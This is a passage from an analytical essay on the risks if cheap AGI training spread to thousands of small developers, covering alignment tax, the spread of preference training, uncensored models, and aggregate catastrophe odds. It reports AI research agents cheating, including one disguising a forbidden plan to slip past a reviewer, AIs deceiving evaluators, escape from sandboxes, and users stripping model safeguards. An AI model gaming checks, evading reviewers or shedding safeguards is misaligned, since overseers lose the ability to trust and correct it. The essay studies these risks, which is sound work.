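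Bigger AIs should therefore contain smaller ones best in long, open contests. A bank's systems would face attacks every day, its AI would learn from each one, and a small criminal group would probably fall behind. The same holds for markets, and for a small AI that tried to gather money and computers gradually, since it would have to keep beating larger rivals that were looking for it. Size matters much less when one hidden act, such as releasing a pathogen, can do the damage. A larger AI could still help survivors by designing treatments quickly, but it couldn't undo the release.

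Big actors could also try to prevent small ones from training a general AI. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, hopes that the first governments to control an aligned general AI will declare a worldwide moratorium on developing and spreading it, share the benefits widely, and use their AI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. Those governments would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage. They would also have to act together before they lost their lead, against small groups whose equipment looks the same as a gamer's.

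## Would more developers make it likelier that someone solves alignment?

A worldwide moratorium would stop careless developers, but it would also stop careful ones who might work out how to align a general AI. Whether more developers would help depends on whether the best effort or the worst one decides the outcome. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes both cases. With a best-shot good, everyone gets the largest amount that any one person provides, as when one laboratory finds a cure that all doctors can use. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets the smallest amount, as when each family on an island builds the sea wall along its own land and the lowest stretch determines how well the island is protected.

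More developers would probably make it likelier that someone solves alignment, because one developer's success may be enough for everyone. They would also make a disaster likelier, because 99 careful developers can't make up for one whose AI kills everyone. Suppose each developer independently has a 1% chance of finding a method that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 10% with ten developers and 63% with 100. If each also has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe is also about 10% with ten developers and 63% with 100.

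Neither label fits perfectly. An alignment method helps only if developers use it, and small developers might ignore one that somebody else found. A large developer might contain a small one's mistake. If the first general AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, the care that other developers take may not matter.

Alignment research also wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of developers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that people would leave the work to others most often when the result depended only on the best effort, and least often when it depended only on the worst. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. A company that expects someone else to solve alignment can likewise spend its money elsewhere.

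Under the weakest-link result, each developer has a reason to be careful only if it expects all the others to be careful too. The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil reported in 1990 that groups of 14 to 16 people playing a weakest-link game soon fell to the lowest possible effort. Tens of thousands of developers would find it much harder to trust each other.

### What extra developers could add

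Many independent groups could test more ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to work on them.

Cheap training would also let outsiders study leading systems directly. Today a university can't afford to train a leading language model, so its researchers mostly study small open-weight ones, and the findings don't always carry over. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their best methods for small models on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

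If training a general AI cost $5,000, a safety group with a $500,000 grant could train 100 of them, changing one thing at a time. The group could deliberately train a deceptive one to check whether its tests caught the deception. At $500,000 a run, the same grant would pay for only one AI, so the group couldn't compare the effects of different changes.

Such experiments would be risky, because any of the 100 AIs might escape. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes calls for researchers to work out how to test an AI in a sandbox, cut off from the outside world, before the new kind of AI looks relevant. He also expects this kind of AI to keep learning after training, so it might lack a dangerous skill when tested and acquire it later.

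Extra groups help only to the extent that they try different things. Suppose each approach to alignment has a 2% chance of working. If a hundred groups tried a hundred unrelated approaches, there would be an 87% chance that at least one works. If they all used the same five, the chance would be about 10%. Copying seems likely, because a cheap algorithm would spread as shared code, and most people who downloaded it would probably also use whatever safety method came with it.

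Some groups might also wrongly believe they were helping. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who is looking for a more powerful successor to language models already describes the work in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks they are generally sincere but mistaken.

A best-shot good also requires someone to recognize the best shot. Suppose each group has a 1% chance of finding a method that works and a 10% chance of finding one that only seems to. A hundred groups would produce, on average, one real solution and ten false ones, and a thousand groups would produce ten real solutions and 100 false ones. Unless someone can tell them apart, a developer who picks a convincing method has a one-in-eleven chance of picking a real one in either case.

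### What a crowded race costs

A developer that is far ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety. A group two years ahead could test for six months and still be first, which a group two weeks ahead could not do. Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown would require excellent secrecy and one group well in front, which would use up its lead testing in small steps. He expects this to gain months at best. With thousands of developers using the same published method, most leads would be short, and those who paused to be careful would fall behind those who didn't.

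Experienced safety researchers would also be spread thin. If the world had 1,000 very good alignment researchers, ten developers could hire 100 each, but most of 10,000 developers would have none. This would make it harder to notice that a particular AI is going wrong, which takes someone who is watching that AI and knows what to look for. It would matter less for finding an alignment method, since researchers can publish and work together wherever they are.

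These drawbacks would appear sooner than the benefits, because careful experiments take months or years, while one hurried developer can cause a disaster in its first successful run. More developers would help most if early versions of the new AI stayed weak for a long time, so that outsiders could study them safely. Ryan and Christiano expect this kind of gradual progress. If Byrnes is right about a sudden jump, most newcomers would barely have started studying the AI when it happened.

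### One Western project or several?

A related debate is whether the US government should create a single Western AGI project, by merging the leading companies' work or closing down all but the leader. The arguments are about racing, security and power.

A merger would remove the rivalry between Western companies, though teams within the merged project might still compete. Regulation could also slow a race between separate companies. Rivalry also does some good, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

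A merger's effect on a race with China is harder to predict. A merged project could pool the companies' chips, extend its lead and use some of that lead to work on safety. But bureaucracy might slow it down, and China might respond by pooling its own resources. Some people would welcome the delay because it would give alignment researchers more time. They cite nuclear fusion, where they think progress stalled after funders concentrated on one type of reactor. Their critics reply that fusion stalled for lack of better materials, and that the Manhattan Project was centralized and fast.

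One project would have fewer systems to protect and could get more help from government security agencies. Keeping a secret is itself a weakest-link problem, because a spy would need to get into only the worst-guarded of several projects. But a single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign governments would try harder to break in.

The main objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western rival able to expose wrongdoing, and less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. A few insiders could more easily train its AI to be secretly loyal to them, which might help them take over the government. Outside oversight and a duty to sell access would reduce the danger, but a project this powerful would find rules easier to ignore than competitors.

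Whether to prefer several projects depends partly on how likely loss of control is. Someone who thinks it unlikely has good reason to worry more about a dictatorship, and so to prefer several projects, while someone who thinks it likely would care mostly about how careful the first successful project was, regardless of how many others there were.

Cheap training would make much of this debate obsolete, because no government could merge tens of thousands of developers or even find them all. A single project could still help by keeping the algorithm secret while it worked on alignment. But it would have to discover the algorithm before any researcher who publishes openly, and it might pursue only the alignment ideas its managers liked.

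### Byrnes's case for starting early

Byrnes thinks researchers have to work out alignment and testing while the new kind of AI is still obscure and good only for toy demonstrations, or even earlier. He argues that if this AI will resemble the brain, they can start now by studying brains, as he does.

He doesn't expect the new AIs to help in time. By the time they could do useful alignment research, he thinks, they could very easily invent a superintelligence, because that would take only a little more trial and error. Alignment would still need difficult conceptual work and the ability to foresee new problems. Every developer with such an AI would have to hold back from building a superintelligence while the AI worked on alignment.

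An unaligned AI would also have no reason to care whether its alignment research was right. Byrnes argues that at best it would try to impress the people judging its work, who can easily fall for bad ideas, and at worst it would try to deceive them.

Secrecy would hamper alignment researchers as much as defenders. While the method was secret, only insiders could study the real system, and once outsiders learned it, little time would be left. The benefits of having many alignment researchers therefore depend on a period when outsiders know the method but nobody can yet use it to build a superintelligence. Byrnes expects hardly any such period.

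Help from language models is a separate matter because they already exist. Byrnes favors using them but expects only mundane help. Experiments in 2026 tested that forecast.

### What AI alignment researchers did in 2026

The clearest success came in April. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on a small version of a big problem, which is how people could train an AI smarter than themselves:

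1. A weak language model with half a billion parameters played the part of the human supervisor, and a stronger one with 4 billion played the smarter AI.
2. The strong model learned from the weak model's judgments, some of which were wrong.
3. The score was 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results, and reached 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000. On problems it hadn't been developed for, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Another of their methods made coding worse, and the gains didn't carry over measurably to Sonnet 4. Anthropic says it chose the problem because a single score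 measures success, which is rare in alignment.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems. They gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known faults in language models, such as deception, flattery and obeying hidden instructions. Each agent proposed a way to retrain a small model, tested it for about half an hour on one chip, and repeated this for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen.

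Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write down one idea and couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training examples for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic eventually released. This result is the most relevant to Byrnes's argument, because an AI improved the behavior of a slightly more capable one. But the audit covered only the ten chosen faults, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training.

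Agents did much worse at open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

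Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Newer models may also do better. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model.

### Errors that nobody catches

The agents also cheated. In Anthropic's April experiment, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In some, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

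An honest agent could still mislead its users. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, argues that some research tasks have no clear standard of success and that people make consistent errors in judging them. Deciding whether a test on a weak AI is evidence about a stronger one is such a task. Training an agent to please human judges removes only the errors they notice. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the rest, but in alignment the first clear sign might be a dangerous AI already in use.

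They also worry that safety papers may share the same error, which would make their combined evidence weaker. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors were unrelated, the chance that all ten were wrong would be less than one in 100,000. If all ten relied on one theory with a 30% chance of being false, it could be as high as 30%.

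Ten thousand small developers who used the same open-weight model as their research assistant would share its mistakes and might mostly try the same things. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents without assigned directions soon settled on a few similar ideas, and that they did much better when each got a different starting point. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique. Starting from different human ideas didn't improve results there, so variety may matter less when the known techniques already work.

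### Would this help with a different kind of AI?

The agents' engineering skill would probably carry over to brain-like AI, but their rapid trial and error might not. If testing a method meant training a new AI from scratch, 150 attempts would cost $750,000 at $5,000 each and take about 17 years on one set of ten gaming cards. A large company could run all 150 at once, so even with cheap training it would learn faster than a small safety group.

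The benchmarks would be harder to reuse. They measure faults that researchers already know how to recognize in language models. In addition, 74% of the agents' methods drew on material written by the model being retrained, which works partly because a language model has learned from human text what an honest answer looks like. A brain-like AI would start without that knowledge, and its developers would need to find out which rewards and lessons led it to care about people. Chen and colleagues concede that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new to have a benchmark.

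Until an early brain-like AI exists, most alignment work is conceptual, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at choosing directions and at abandoning bad ones. Unlike the Riemann proof, which a computer could check line by line, a claim that an unbuilt AI would be safe can't be checked by a program.

Better language models could still weaken Byrnes's objection about timing. If they became good at conceptual research before anyone found the cheap algorithm, alignment researchers would have capable help in the period when he says the work has to happen. But the same models would also help people search for the algorithm, where progress is easier to measure than in alignment research.

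## Would small developers use an alignment method made by others?

If someone published a method for aligning brain-like AGI and training were cheap, the developers who needed the method might be thousands of strangers whom nobody supervises. Most would probably weigh the advantages to them of using it against the disadvantages.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system aligned. The LessWrong entry *alignment tax* describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, an aligned AI works as well as an unaligned one, and nobody has a reason to skip alignment. If the tax is as high as possible, aligning an AI makes it useless, so developers have to choose between an unaligned AI and none. Real methods probably fall in between.

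The table breaks the tax into parts, with invented figures for a developer about to spend $5,000 and two weeks training a general AI.

| Part of the tax | Working from a published paper | Using a ready-made package |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 20% more training, or $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Skill | A specialist for three months, about $50,000 | Almost nothing |
| Delay | Over three months | About three days |
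| Lost capability | The AI gets 10% less done | 10% less |

The specialist costs ten times as much as the training. The same salary would add little to the budget of a company spending $50 million on a run. Expertise is therefore the largest part of the alignment tax for a small developer. Packaging reduces this part the most, because one team can put its know-how into code that everyone else runs. Packaging doesn't restore lost capability, which affects the developer for as long as the AI is in use.

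Paul Christiano has suggested dealing with the tax by making developers willing to pay it or by making it smaller. Small developers have less reason to pay than a large company with a reputation to protect, but somebody else could pay for them. Covering the $1,000 of extra compute for each of 10,000 developers would cost $10 million, which a large charitable foundation could afford. A subsidy would be less likely to persuade a developer whose aligned AI had to compete with rivals' unaligned AIs.

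### How training on human feedback spread

Large labs developed one alignment method that hobbyists now use routinely, which is training on human feedback. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe the standard version:

1. People compare answers from a language model and choose the ones they prefer.
2. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people will like.
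3. The original model then learns, through reinforcement learning, to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of training on human feedback in 2017 and used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. For a full-sized version, the feedback training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. It lowered some scores on standard language tests, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original training.

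Developers wanted this training because it made their models more useful. A language model without it continues whatever text it receives, so it might respond to a question with more questions. For a small extra cost, OpenAI got a much better product, which it released as ChatGPT later that year.

Small developers still faced a high tax. They couldn't easily pay people to compare thousands of answers, and the reinforcement learning was unstable and usually kept four models in memory at once. In 2023 researchers at Stanford published a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. A developer collects pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, and a program adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair:

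loss = −log σ(β × [log(p_better / q_better) − log(p_worse / q_worse)])

Here p is the probability that the model now gives a particular answer, and q is the same probability before DPO. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can change from its original state. With β = 1, σ is 0.5 at the start. If the model becomes twice as likely to give the better answer and half as likely to give the worse one, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The program needs only the model and a frozen copy of it.

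In October 2023 a team at Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr. GPT-4, rather than people, judged the answers, and the training took a few hours on 16 data-center chips. Zephyr beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model on a common test of conversation, although Meta had collected more than a million human comparisons. But the team removed the built-in safety alignment from its training data after finding that this made Zephyr more helpful and raised its score. It warned that the model would probably produce harmful text if asked.

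Anyone can install *TRL*, a free software library from Hugging Face that includes DPO and several similar methods. When Hugging Face released version 1 in March 2026, the blog Halfbuilt put downloads at 3 million a month, about eight times as many as its closest competitors combined. The number of users must be far smaller, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. Other programmers have built simpler tools on top of TRL, including one for people with a single graphics card, according to a course page from the college VIPS.

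*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* finds some truth in the hope that AI will become safe because people will pay for safety once they use AI for important work. But it doesn't expect this to solve the problem. Zephyr supports both parts of this view, since its developers eagerly adopted the part of alignment that made the model helpful but dropped the part that made it refuse.

### Measures that mainly protect other people

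Safety testing, published reports and filtered training data do less for the developer who pays for them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, one from each organization. They looked for several kinds of safeguard:

- Six reports mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, two of them in three sentences or fewer.
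- Only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss described testing what people could do with the model after tampering with it.
- None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or any technique for tracing copies.

Casper and colleagues looked at six image and video models, most of them commonly used for deepfakes, and found that only two of the models' reports mentioned filtering data for safety. They warn that developers may take precautions they don't report.

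Compute requirements can't explain all of this. One data filter that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the compute needed for training, about as small a share as OpenAI used for human feedback. The filter also removed many harmless documents, and building it took skill. Still, a developer who uses human feedback gets a better product, while the benefit of filtering out information about dangerous germs goes almost entirely to other people.

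*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, although the questions and some of the companies were different. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30. IBM scored 95, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers probably ask for this kind of documentation, a pressure that hobbyists don't face because they have no customers.

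Both surveys cover established organizations, and nobody seems to have surveyed small developers. Small developers have fewer staff, less to lose from bad publicity and little contact with regulators, so they probably take fewer of these precautions unless the precautions are built into the software they use.

Packaging can spread a measure that protects other people if the measure then takes almost no money or effort to adopt. Encrypting a website mostly protects its visitors, and at the start of 2016 only about 40% of the pages that Firefox users opened were encrypted. Let's Encrypt, a new non-profit, then gave website owners free security certificates and software that installed them automatically. Browsers also began to label unencrypted sites as insecure. By 2020 about 80% of those pages were encrypted. Website owners had a reason to act because they depend on browsers to reach visitors,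 whereas someone who trains an AI on their own graphics cards doesn't depend on any company in that way.

### Safeguards that users remove

Some people remove safeguards that developers have already built into their models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models, altered to stop them refusing harmful requests, among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. In April 2023, 42 new ones appeared, compared with 872 in March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total. A few popular models probably account for much of that total, and one person may download a model many times.

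10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a narrower count and found 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies, mostly so that the models would run on ordinary computers. A language model sorted the results and nobody checked its accuracy by hand, so these counts are rough.

Removing safeguards from models became much more common once a free program, released in late 2025, automated it. People had been publishing about 89 original uncensored models a month, and in the following months they published about 338 a month. The number of accounts publishing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Easy-to-use software can therefore spread the removal of a safeguard just as effectively as the safeguard itself.

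Taking the models down after they are posted does little good. One account that had posted 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of those models still exist elsewhere.

Many of the people who remove safeguards probably don't intend any harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or for writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. The largest group was general chatbots, which presumably appeal to people who are tired of refusals. Uncensored models were less than 2% of the language models that Lin and colleagues examined, so most people who publish a model don't set out to remove its safeguards.

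Users who make these alterations remove the part of alignment that protects other people but keep the part that makes the model follow their instructions.

### Can developers make safeguards harder to remove?

Researchers have had little success so far in building safeguards that survive tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that their defenses withstand thousands of hostile training examples, but independent testers usually defeat them much sooner. The defenses that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which adds to the alignment tax. Overcoming even a defense that resists thousands of steps of hostile training might take only minutes and tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues think developers can at best make tampering inconvenient.

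Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better, since users can't easily recover knowledge that the model never learned. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to give more lasting protection than filtering out toxic language or one narrow topic. But filtering proved ineffective when researchers tried it on gpt-oss, and a model trained without any material on a subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook.

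This research would do little to restrain small developers who train their own general AI. It is designed for cases where a careful developer trains a model and a stranger tampers with it later, but someone training from scratch can simply leave the safeguard out. A brain-like AI would also keep learning after training, so it could read whatever had been filtered out of its training data. The safeguards would therefore depend on small developers wanting to keep them.

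### What a package for brain-like AGI might contain

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns almost everything from experience and a part that steers the learning. He places the steering part mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is mostly innate, and it signals that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains that the learning part could learn almost anything, and the steering part determines what it has to learn.

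In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes expects that the source code of a brain-like AGI will have a slot for a reward function, where programmers "can put whatever they want". If they put in the wrong thing, he thinks, the AI will be callously indifferent to human welfare. An alignment package would mainly fill this slot, and might contain:

- a reward function that researchers have tested on AIs of the same design and size;
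- a training environment in which the AI learns about people and what it means to treat them well;
- a sandbox for the early period when the AI's goals are still forming and it might behave dangerously;
- checks that stop the training if the AI shows signs of deceiving its developer or trying to escape;
- a way to send out corrections when somebody finds a fault.

Nobody has built an alignment package for general AI that small developers could use. Byrnes thinks one of the most important open problems is which reward signals produce human social instincts, and he has proposed partial answers. He notes that reinforcement learning researchers have worked much harder on how to maximize a reward than on what the reward should be.

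Users could easily break a package that worked well when they downloaded it. Suppose the reward function gives the AI up to 10 points a day for treating people well, and a user who wants help with a business adds one point for every dollar the AI earns. If the business makes $1,000 a day, a 2% rise in income is worth 20 points, twice the maximum for treating people well. The AI would then learn to sacrifice people's interests for small gains in income.

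Other changes would look like sensible ways to save time or get more out of the AI. A user might skip part of the training environment, or give the AI ten times as many artificial neurons as the researchers had tested. Many users would also switch off a check that often stopped training needlessly. A check that raised a false alarm on 5% of days would stop about half of all two-week training runs.

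Ordinary software often crashes when somebody breaks it, but an AI with a damaged reward function might do its job better than before, at least for a while. The user would have no reason to suspect a problem and might share the altered version as an improvement.

### Careless, confident and malicious users

A careless developer would change as little as possible and probably never read the instructions. They would use a good alignment method if it came in the same download as the training code and was already switched on. Most small developers would probably behave this way, at least at first, so turning the method on by default could do more than trying to persuade them to use it.

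If somebody published bare training code and safety researchers released a package with an alignment method six months later, careless developers would already have copied the bare code into thousands of projects. The discoverer of a cheap algorithm could avoid this by not publishing it until the package was ready, but might not be able to keep it secret that long.

A confident developer would read the package's code and try to improve it. The closest existing example is people who alter open-weight models, though 61% of the accounts that 10a Labs found had published only one uncensored model. The package could rerun its tests after each change and warn about problems, but the developer could delete the tests. Developers would be more likely to leave the package alone if it was the fastest and most capable version available, because they would gain little by changing it. Developers adopted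 human feedback for a similar reason.

A malicious developer would want only intent alignment. Carrying out a plan with an AI requires being able to direct it, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely. They note that the researchers who developed constitutional AI, in which a language model provides the feedback instead of people, admitted in 2022 that their method also made it easier to train harmful systems.

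Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the danger of misuse depends on whose goals the AI follows. An AI aligned to its owner gives no weight to anyone else, but one aligned to everyone's interests would be much harder for its owner to misuse. Misuse also gets easier if the AI keeps adjusting to its owner's goals as they change. If its goals only match the owner's at the start, they may stop matching partway through a long plan.

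This suggests that researchers should publish a package that makes an AI care about people in general, without also publishing an equally good method for making it obey. A criminal would then have to replace the reward function and solve intent alignment alone. But in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd expects developers to make the first AGIs follow orders, because that seems easier than giving an AI good values and people who run AGI projects like power. Small developers would probably prefer obedience too, since an obedient AI is more convenient than one that might object. The method that appealed most to honest users would then also be the most useful to criminals.

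Michael Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that much alignment work speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to dangerous technologies. His argument is stronger for methods that only make an AI obey its owner than for an alignment package that careless developers would use. Without such a package, those developers might lose control of their AIs without meaning any harm. Withholding it would also do little to stop people who want everyone dead, since some of them may not care whether they can control their AI.

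## How does the risk add up across many independent developers?

Some developers would skip an alignment package or break it, and a few would want to do harm. Even if each developer were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them did could be high. If n developers each train a general AI, and each independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one is

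1 − (1 − p)^n

The term 1 − p is the chance that one developer causes no catastrophe. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that none of the n developers causes one.

| Developers | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |

If ten developers each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 1%. With 10,000 developers, the low end of what Byrnes expects, the same risk per developer makes a catastrophe almost certain. To keep the total at 1%, each of the 10,000 would have to be about a thousand times safer.

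The formula counts each developer once, as if the danger ended when training finished. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) separates step hazard, the danger of training a stronger AI with unknown properties, from state hazard, the danger of having an AI in use, which builds up month by month. If 10,000 AIs each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any month, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years would be about 70%.

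### Shared flaws

Developers who download the same code would make the same mistakes. Suppose they all use one alignment method, which has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that always leads to catastrophe. The total risk is then 50% whether there is one developer or 10,000, because the method either works for everyone or fails the first time. If ten developers each used a different method with an independent 50% chance of such a flaw, the total risk would be 99.9%.

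Most flaws would probably show up only occasionally. If a flawed method caused a catastrophe in one use out of a thousand, the total risk would be about 0.5% with ten developers and 32% with a thousand. With more developers, it would level off at 50%, the chance that the method is flawed.

A widely shared method also builds up a track record. If a method had a 50% chance of being flawed, and a flawed method failed in one use out of ten, then 50 safe uses would lower the chance that it was flawed to about 0.5%. This evidence would be worth much less if the flaw appeared only in AIs above a certain level of ability, or if the AIs were hiding it. Variety among developers helps while researchers are still looking for an alignment method, but once a good one exists, it is safer for everyone to use it unchanged.

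Sharing technology may also change how developers behave. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are more alike. They also describe an opposite effect, in which companies hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### A few careless developers

Using the same p for every developer hides most of the danger if developers differ. For example, if 9,990 careful developers each pose a one-in-a-million risk and ten careless ones each pose a 10% risk, the careful group's combined risk is about 1% and the careless group's is about 65%. Halving each careful developer's risk would lower the total by less than a quarter of a percentage point, while stopping the ten careless developers would lower it to about 1%.

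Average caution is therefore a poor guide to the total risk. A larger group is also more likely to include someone extreme, such as an omnicidal actor, whose p could be close to the chance that their plan works. A race adds the problem that a careless developer may win. *To regulate or not* (2019) models teams competing to build AI. In the model, larger groups are more likely to contain at least one team that always ignores safety, and that team wins the race.

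### When one event ends the series

Later developers count only if the world stays much the same after the earlier ones finish. A superintelligence that was strong enough to protect everyone, or to stop others from training, would end the series. If each developer in turn has a probability s of building such a system and a probability p of causing a catastrophe first, then with very many developers the total risk is

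p / (p + s)

With p at 0.1% and s at 1%, this comes to about 9%, even with 10,000 developers. With both at 0.1%, it is 50%. The total now depends on the ratio of p to s, and adding more developers hardly changes it. This fits Byrnes's expectation that the first superintelligence would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, how careful the first developer to finish is matters much more than how many others could have finished later.

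A smaller disaster could also end the series by alarming governments into banning private training. But they would still have to find the developers to enforce the ban, and an early disaster might be too large for anyone to learn from.

### Well-meaning people who misjudge

A developer with good intentions can still do great harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all care about the common good, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each person estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the further that person's estimate tends to be above the true value.

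Publishing a cheap training algorithm could be such an action. Suppose publishing it would do one unit of harm, and each discoverer's estimate of that harm has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A lone discoverer would publish by mistake 16% of the time, when they underestimate the harm by more than one unit. With five discoverers who judge independently, at least one publishes 58% of the time. The table extends the calculation to larger groups and more harmful actions.

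| People able to act | Harm of 1 unit | Harm of 2 units | Harm of 3 units | Harm of 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 90% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 27% |

About one person in 30,000 would misjudge an action that does four units of harm, but among 10,000 people there is a 27% chance that at least one would. The last row applies to decisions that every small developer would face, such as whether an AI is safe enough to connect to the internet.

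Bostrom and colleagues give several real examples. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Many others could have done the same. Eighty years later the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium might produce an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because he feared that Germany was building a bomb. His disclosure set off the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

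The proposed remedy, called the principle of conformity, is for each person to become less willing to act alone. People could share their information, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. They could also ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, where harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, each of four people should act only if they estimate the action's value at more than one unit. By my calculation, this threshold cuts the chance that an action doing one unit of harm goes ahead from about 50% to 9%, while an action doing one unit of good still goes ahead 94% of the time.

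American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research that combined the DNA of different organisms until they had discussed the risks. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, the next year, where they agreed on guidelines.

Bostrom and colleagues note, as an objection to their own principle, that people who defy the majority sometimes do good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. Many scientific advances also came from people whom their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones, and that scientists today face less pressure to conform than scholars once did.

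The remedies could work for a handful of researchers who discover the algorithm, especially if they know each other. They would do much less to restrain thousands of anonymous developers, many of whom would act for their own benefit and wouldn't know how many others were making the same choice. The model also exaggerates the effect when people make similar errors. For example, developers who had read the same reassuring papers would be more likely to all act or all hold back.

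The same reasoning works in reverse when any one party can block something good. If a treaty to restrict dangerous training needed every government's consent, the government most pessimistic about the treaty would decide whether it took effect.

### How racing changes p

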